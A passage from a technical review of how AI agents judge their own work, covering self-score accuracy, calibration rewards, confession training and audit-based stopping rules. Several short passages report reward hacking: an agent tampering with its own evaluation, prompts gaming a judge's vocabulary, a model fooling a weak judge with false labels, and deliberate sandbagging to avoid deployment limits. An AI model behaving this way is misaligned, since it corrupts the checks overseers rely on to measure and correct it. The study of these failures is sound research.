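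Agents practised under lenient rules and took tests under stricter ones. For example, Snake ignored collisions and Minesweeper allowed two extra lives during practice, while one collision or one mine ended a test game. The tests used different random seeds, so agents could not memorise the boards. Seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each played 30 practice games and took a three-game test at the start and after every third practice game. The agents carried their experience forward either as the raw record of earlier games with their self-scores or as a page of tips they had written from that record.

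Shi and colleagues compared the self-score with the true reward on 116,117 moves. They counted the two as agreeing if both were positive or neither was. The last column of the table gives the correlation between agreement during a block of three practice games and the change in test score that followed.

| Game | Agreement | Predicted a reward but got none | Got a reward it had not predicted | Correlation with next change |
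|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% | −0.01 |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% | 0.07 |
| Nullify | 83% | 17% | 0.4% | −0.03 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% | −0.04 |
| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Tetris | 85% | 15% | 0.2% | −0.05 |
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 29% | 4% | −0.01 |

An agent can reach high agreement without judging well, because most moves in several games earn nothing. If only one move in 20 earns a reward, an agent that always predicts zero will match the actual reward 95 per cent of the time. Agreement was lowest in Chess and Trust Evolution, where the reward depends on hidden rules or on an opponent's strategy. In Plants vs. Zombies, agents usually knew whether a move would earn something, but their estimates of how much were far off.

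Across all the games, the correlation between agreement and the next change in test score was −0.010. Shi and colleagues conclude that accurate self-judging is not enough for improvement, because the agent also has to turn its judgements into better play. That is plausible, but the tests were too small to show that accuracy doesn't matter. In Nullify, a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. If an agent wins half its games and learns nothing, its average over three games will still change by about 0.4 from one test to the next. Noise on that scale would hide all but a strong relationship. Shi and colleagues also relied on differences in accuracy that happened to arise, whereas Ouyang and colleagues varied accuracy deliberately. They too found little effect between 70 and 90 per cent.

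Tips worked about as well overall as the raw record. Of 49 pairings of a model with a game, tips led to more improvement in 25, the raw record in 21, and three were tied. Results varied widely between models on the same game. On Chess, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.53 with tips and 0.02 with the raw record, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.21 with tips and 0.55 with the raw record.

Useful tips were specific enough to act on. For Tetris, o3-mini's tips were to look at the next block as well as the current one, try different rotations and avoid leaving holes. GPT-4o's advice for Snake was to move towards food and avoid walls, which is sound but too general to help with any particular board, and its score fell from 1 to 0. An accurate self-score would not have made that advice more specific.

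### Agent versions

A developer can also select among whole versions of an agent. An evolutionary search starts with one or more versions, makes altered copies, scores each on a set of tasks, keeps the best and repeats. It might alter a prompt, a program or all of the agent's code. Lo and Zhao's examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which improve programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code.

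The score that decides which version survives can come from a model. In a tournament, a model compares two candidates at a time, and the results feed into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of contests. The winner of each contest takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, ranks them this way, and Google has reported that higher ratings go with more accurate answers on questions with known answers. That is evidence that the ratings carry information. But an Elo rating only compares a candidate with the others in the tournament. If every hypothesis is wrong, one of them will still finish first, and a new hypothesis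 has no answer key to reveal this.

AlphaEvolve instead gets external scores by running each candidate program and measuring the result. Mathematical proofs can also be checked externally. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, the search took about 88 hours, and the agents then spent 17 hours writing the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Lean will reject a proof with a gap, however confident the agents are. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant to prove.

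Earlier systems relied on people for this kind of judgement. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

An external score can also mislead if the software that computes it has a fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, rated the quality of code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the judge's instructions. The system kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the evaluation software recorded a 3 for every quality by default. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 reduced the average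 error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder text. A measure of ranking would have exposed the fault at once, since a constant score doesn't separate good code from bad.

Prompt searches can also exploit a judge's preference for certain words. In another of Wahi's examples, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. These cases come from one engineer's account of production systems with small test sets, so they show that such failures happen, but not how often.

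A search that can alter an agent's code may also be able to alter the code that scores the agent. One variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by interfering with its evaluation.

### Undoing a bad choice

The developer can undo all three kinds of selection, but the cost of an error depends on how many tasks it reaches first. Suppose the bug-repair agent handles 100 bugs a day, and the developer takes 30 days to discover each mistake:

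| What the agent wrongly kept | Tasks affected in 30 days | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A draft | 1 | Discard it |
| A memory retrieved for 2 per cent of bugs | 60 | Delete it and any lessons based on it |
| A prompt used for every bug | 3,000 | Restore the previous version |

Deleting a memory removes its advice but not the lessons the agent drew from attempts that followed that advice. The developer can find and delete those lessons only if they recorded which memories the agent used on each attempt. Shi and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues (2026), who found that one defective skill in an agent's library can contaminate its later behaviour. Reflexion limits this risk by keeping only the latest few lessons, but it loses good ones too.

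Prompts and memories have the advantage that people can read them and see what changed between versions. But Wahi points out that people can't tell what a change will do just by reading it. One added line can alter an agent's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do almost nothing.

Weights are harder to repair selectively than written memories. Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for 19 rounds on its own practice games, keeping moves with high self-scores and dropping or correcting those with low ones. Its test score on Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as high as 30, the maximum for a ten-round game, although reaching 30 requires an opponent that never retaliates. Its score on Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there. Restoring the original weights would recover the Plants vs. Zombies score but lose the gains on Trust Evolution.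 With written memories, the developer could delete the lessons about one game and keep the rest.

Deleting a draft or memory prevents the agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done outside its own files, such as shipping a faulty repair or sending a customer the wrong refund.

The more tasks a memory affects, the more worthwhile it is to check. An hour-long outcome check may take more time than it saves on a single draft, but for a prompt that will affect 3,000 bugs, it adds only about a second per bug. Wider reach does not by itself justify a stricter threshold, because a good memory reaches as many tasks as a bad one.

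## Tying self-scores to outcomes and deciding when to stop

The first safeguard is to keep the self-score out of the reward. The developer still records the score, but rewards each attempt based only on its outcome. For the bug-repair agent, the reward would come from the hidden tests, and the 9 out of 10 would go into a log. Producing the score takes only a few extra tokens. Most of the work is in getting an outcome for every training attempt, which many developers hoped to avoid by using self-scores. A developer who can check outcomes for only some kinds of task can train on those, and use self-scores on the rest to decide what people should look at first.

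Decoupling would have removed less than half of the grade inflation that Africa and Ting found on summaries. They also warn that decoupling may not be enough for a model that understands what people do with its scores. Such a model might inflate its scores to win trust, to get itself deployed or to influence which transcripts enter the next training set. They did not test this. A developer can at least prevent the last of these by not using self-scores to pick training data, which would couple the scores to training again.

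Decoupling can also make the self-scores less honest. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, points out that an outcome reward applies to everything the agent wrote, including its verdict on its own work. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a bug and says after each whether the repair works:

| Hidden tests | Agent's verdict | Advantage from outcomes | Advantage with a bonus for a correct verdict |
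|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Works | +1 | +1.09 |
| Pass | Broken | +1 | +0.90 |
| Fail | Broken | −1 | −0.90 |
| Fail | Works | −1 | −1.09 |

If the reward depends only on outcomes, training discourages an honest admission of failure as strongly as a false claim of success. It also reinforces the mistaken doubt in the second row. The developer can avoid this by excluding the verdict's tokens from the update, which leaves the agent's self-assessment roughly unchanged, or by rewarding accurate verdicts, as in the last column.

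### Making honesty the best policy

For stated probabilities, the usual reward for accuracy is a penalty based on the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The agent gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

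p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is 30 per cent, claiming 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, while claiming 0.3 gives 0.09. Because p² grows with p, the agent also gains by finding a better answer.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the agent received only the penalty, it could deliberately answer wrongly, report 0 per cent confidence and get a perfect score of 0, whereas an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success, honestly reported, would average −0.21. The penalty must also be bounded. Under the logarithmic score, which puts no limit on the penalty for a confident error, the same honest attempt would average −0.31 even with the reward for correctness included. The agent would then score higher by failing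 deliberately, for a score of 0, on any question it had less than about a 65 per cent chance of getting right.

All of this depends on outcome labels. If the agent's own verdict replaced c, the agent could declare every answer right, report 100 per cent confidence and earn the maximum of 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary correctness reward, and with a second model trained to predict when the first was right. The last two columns average results on six other question sets.

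| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced the calibration error (ECE) and improved the ranking of answers from chance to a useful level. But much of the calibration did not carry over to unfamiliar questions, where the error was still large at 0.21. The second model also did well, and on mathematics it ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. It suits a developer who doesn't want to retrain the agent but can run two large models.

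RLCR's main drawback at run time is longer output. The model wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 under the correctness reward, because it discussed its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. When the researchers told the trained model to skip that discussion, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

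### Agents that use tools

An agent's tools can affect how confident it is in its mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B either a search engine for factual questions or a Python interpreter for mathematics. They measured its average confidence in its wrong answers without the tool, with it, and after reinforcement learning to use it. On HotpotQA, this average rose from 86 per cent without search to 91 with it and 97 after training. On MATH-500, it fell from 97 per cent without the interpreter to 91 with it and 89 after training.

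Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search almost always returns something, which the agent takes as support for its answer. The code-using agent was still overconfident, though, giving its wrong answers an average confidence of 89 per cent.

They then trained search agents with a Brier penalty of adjustable weight:

reward = c − λ(q − c)²

RLCR is the case λ = 1. They also designed a "margin-separated" reward, which gives a right answer between 1 and 1.5 and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on the stated confidence. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

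| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With the full penalty, the model became very good at predicting when it was wrong, but it was wrong far more often. Accuracy also fell sharply for Qwen3-4B, though the larger Qwen2.5-7B improved on this set. The formula for the average reward suggests that accuracy fell because the model had almost no incentive to try hard questions. Trying a question with a 10 per cent chance of success, and reporting that chance honestly, earns only 0.01 more than giving up and claiming 0 per cent. With λ = 1/3, the difference is 0.07.

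With the settings in Xuan and colleagues' main experiments, the margin-separated reward equals exactly 1.5 times the Brier reward with λ = 1/3. GRPO, the training method they used, divides out constant factors, leaving only a small difference in how much a separate formatting penalty counts. The differences between the last two rows therefore probably reflect chance variation between runs. Xuan and colleagues credit the margin-separated reward's better results to the guaranteed gap between right and wrong answers, but the lighter Brier penalty made the difference.

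The gains partly carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. Calibration error fell for all three models, from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen3-4B. However, AUROC also fell for Qwen3-4B, from 0.83 to 0.77, and for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers trained a code-using agent with the same reward, its calibration error on the hard AIME 2025 competition problems remained at 0.52.

### A bonus for the right verdict

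Zhu's method, RefGRPO, uses a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability. The agent translates questions into database queries, sees the results or error messages, and says whether it thinks the query was correct. A verdict that matches the outcome earns a bonus of 0.1 on top of the usual reward of 1 for a correct query. The bonus needs no extra model or labels, since training already requires the outcome. It applies for the first two-thirds of training and then drops to zero, because a permanent bonus can reduce accuracy.

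The table shows results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which could revise each query over several turns. Zhu reports the first three rows, and the last is calculated from the paper's other averages.

| | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 68.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Correct, among queries the agent rejected | 54.3 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| Wrong, among queries it accepted | 25.0 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
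| Accepted, among wrong queries | 73 | 84 | 94 |

By the end, the agent rarely rejected a correct query, mainly because it accepted about 98 per cent of all its queries. Those it rejected were nearly always wrong, but the share of wrong queries it accepted rose to 94 per cent. The trade-off was better in a single-turn test with a smaller model. A version with a constant bonus caught 30 per cent of its errors, compared with 26 per cent after ordinary training, and almost never rejected a correct query.

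The bonus helps explain the false acceptances. The agent gets a higher expected bonus by saying "right" whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, which it usually will be for an agent that succeeds three-quarters of the time. To match the earlier 75 per cent threshold for shipping a repair, a developer could instead set the reward at 1 for accepting a working repair, −3 for accepting a broken one and 0 for rejecting either.

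Zhu also tested whether a calibrated agent could keep learning from its own verdicts once outcomes were no longer available. Two more passes through the data raised the accuracy of a partly trained RefGRPO model from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent, but that of a model trained on outcomes alone rose only from 68.3 to 68.8. The outcome-trained model soon accepted nearly every query, so its rewards were almost all the same and it had little to learn from. This happened even though the update excluded the verdict's tokens, because training the rest of the response still changed the weights that produced the verdict.

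This is encouraging for developers who have outcomes for only part of their data, but two passes are too few to rule out a later collapse like those in other self-reward experiments.

### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

A developer whose model is already overconfident can try supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers. Xie and colleagues argue that this training matches the model's probabilities to how often each answer occurs in the examples. Reinforcement learning instead keeps adding probability to whichever answer earns slightly more reward, until the model is nearly certain. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked if its answer was correct or, in multiple-choice tasks, to the label it chose.

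The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, in different ways on the same seven tasks. Supervised training cut the model's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Direct preference optimisation and further reinforcement learning with GRPO both made its confidence less reliable.

The examples have to come from the model itself. Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent when the researchers used the original solutions to the GSM8K problems, but rose to 94.6 per cent when they used the model's own correct solutions. Again, selecting those solutions requires known answers, and the tests covered the same kinds of task as the training.

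RLCR shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence if the reward penalises it. The two studies measured confidence differently, though, and a model could state modest probabilities in words while its token probabilities remained extreme.

### Keeping the judge current

A judge that was accurate at the start of training may miss the subtler mistakes the agent makes as it improves. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, a critic based on the same model used written criteria to compare answers to open-ended requests. To help the critic keep up with the agent, Moonshot updated it throughout training on the agent's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers.

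Learning to spot false steps in proofs might also make a critic better at judging essays. Some skills plausibly carry over, such as noticing that an answer ignores part of the request. But mathematics problems won't teach the critic to judge whether a web page feels generic. RLCR's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy self-scores lose on unfamiliar tasks. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on other sets, even though all of those questions had definite answers.

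A developer can measure how well the critic's updates from checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work by having people judge a sample of that work at several points in training. If the critic's agreement with those people falls while its accuracy on checkable tasks holds steady, the updates aren't carrying over. The updates take little extra work when the training run already includes checkable tasks.

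### A separate reward for admitting faults

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to reward honesty separately. A model first answers a request and then writes a "confession", in which it lists what a good answer should have done, says whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. The confession's reward depends only on honesty and has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting that it cheated.

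The judge of the confession can make mistakes too. Barak and colleagues argue that a model will still learn to be honest if honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose the judge accepts false denials half the time. Confessing then earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

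One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. In one, the model admitted that it had labelled the sentences but failed to match the counts.

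On other tests of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to report that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The trained model often reported that it had given wrong answers but omitted that it gave them to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers.

Confession training needs no correct answers, so developers can add it to any training task, though it requires generating and judging a second output. Its main weakness is that a model can confess only the faults it has detected. Barak and colleagues found that honest confessions were less likely when the model had failed because it was confused. The method is therefore better suited to false reports, such as an agent claiming to have read files it never opened, than to mistakes the agent has not noticed, such as a repair that doesn't work.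 A fixed confession form can also miss faults its designers didn't anticipate, and confessions report misbehaviour only after it has happened.

### Combining many self-scores with a few audits

However the developer trains the agent, some outcome checks have to continue. If full checks are expensive, the developer can audit a random sample and use it to correct the self-scores. Suppose 10,000 repairs have an average self-score of 0.80. On 200 audited repairs, the self-scores run 0.45 higher than the outcomes on average. The corrected estimate of the success rate is

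0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35

The correction removes the average bias, but the uncertainty depends mostly on the 200 audits. With a success rate near 35 per cent, the audited outcomes alone would give an estimate with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points either way. The 10,000 self-scores reduce that margin only if they rank repairs well. If their correlation with outcomes is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.2, the margin falls to about 5.7 points. If every repair gets the same score of 0.80, the margin doesn't change.

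A developer who wants to know how often accepted work fails can calculate the number of audits in advance. For an expected failure rate r and a margin of error e, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

If about 30 per cent of accepted repairs fail, estimating that rate to within 5 points takes 323 audits. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 1,291. At an hour per audit, one person would need about eight weeks for the smaller set of audits and about 32 weeks for the larger.

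Asking an agent for several answers to the same question is an easier way to check its confidence than an audit, though it can't replace one. If only one answer can be right, the agent's probabilities for the different answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent. An agent that gives 80 per cent to one answer and 70 per cent to another must be overconfident. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR kept these sums close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA, but they still exceeded 100 per cent on unfamiliar questions.

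### Why agreement is not improvement

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that more frequent agreement between an agent's conclusions and its assessments of them is not by itself evidence of progress, though a developer without audits might find it reassuring. In philosophy, epistemic akrasia means believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified. An agent appears to be in this state when it keeps a conclusion that its own review has rejected. The obvious fix is to make it withdraw the conclusion.

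That fix assumes the review is right, but a disagreement between an agent's conclusion and its review doesn't show which is wrong. An agent might conclude that an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. If its review rejects the conclusion, the agent should give it up. Another agent might correctly find a security flaw in a program, only for its review to reject the finding because a usually reliable evaluator has warned that such investigations tend to be faulty. That agent should keep its conclusion.

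Agolli illustrates the point with two groups of 1,000 conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions rest on sound reasoning, and the agent's review rejects all 1,000, but the agent keeps 140 anyway. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. Making the agent obey its review would discard mostly sound conclusions in the first group and mostly unsound ones in the second. Making the review approve whatever the agent keeps would raise the number of correct reviews from 900 to 950 in the first group and lower it from 900 to 850 in the second. Either change would make the review agree perfectly with the agent's decisions in both groups.

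A review that is usually right can also be a poor guide when it disagrees with the agent. In another of Agolli's examples, the review is right about 920 of 1,000 conclusions, but the agent keeps 101 conclusions that the review rejects, and 57 of those are sound. The agent keeps them because of a signal that the review can't use, so the review is most likely to be wrong in the disputed cases. These examples are hypothetical, and Agolli notes that no study has yet shown a real system with such a signal.

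The disputed cases are still the best ones to audit. In the same example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are unsound, compared with one in 39 of those that the agent keeps and the review approves. Training the agent and the review to agree would erase that difference. Agreement can also be misleading in practice. In Zhu's results, the agent endorsed its own queries more often as training went on, including a growing share of the wrong ones.

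### When to stop

A developer should therefore decide when to stop by watching outcomes, with cheaper signs as early warnings:

| Sign | Outcome checks needed | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-scores rise while audited success stays flat | Yes | The audit is too small to show a real gain |
| The false acceptance rate rises | Yes, on accepted and rejected work | The remaining failures are harder to spot |
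| The agent accepts almost everything | No | It now succeeds almost every time |
| Answers to the same question lose variety | No | It has settled on the right answers |

The last two signs can also appear in successful training, so they justify an immediate audit but not abandoning the run. In Zhu's continued training, the model that stopped learning accepted nearly all its queries, while the one that improved accepted about 83 per cent. Loss of variety is worth tracking because majority-vote training can raise average accuracy while reducing the number of problems a model can solve when given several attempts.

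Small audits can't detect small changes. If the success rate is near 35 per cent, two separate audits of 200 repairs can differ by about nine points through chance alone. Suppose the average self-score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while audited success rises from 35 to 37 per cent. The two-point gain may not be real, but the gap between self-score and audited success has grown by 18 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The developer should stop training, return to the last version from before the gap widened, and change the reward before training again.

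It is best to set these limits before training starts, because people who see a promising curve may want to loosen them. The audited tasks must also stay out of the training data, or the agent may learn them.

After choosing the final version, the developer needs to audit it again on new tasks to get an unbiased estimate of its success rate. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 35 per cent and the developer audits 200 repairs from each, the version that scores best will appear to succeed about 40 per cent of the time.
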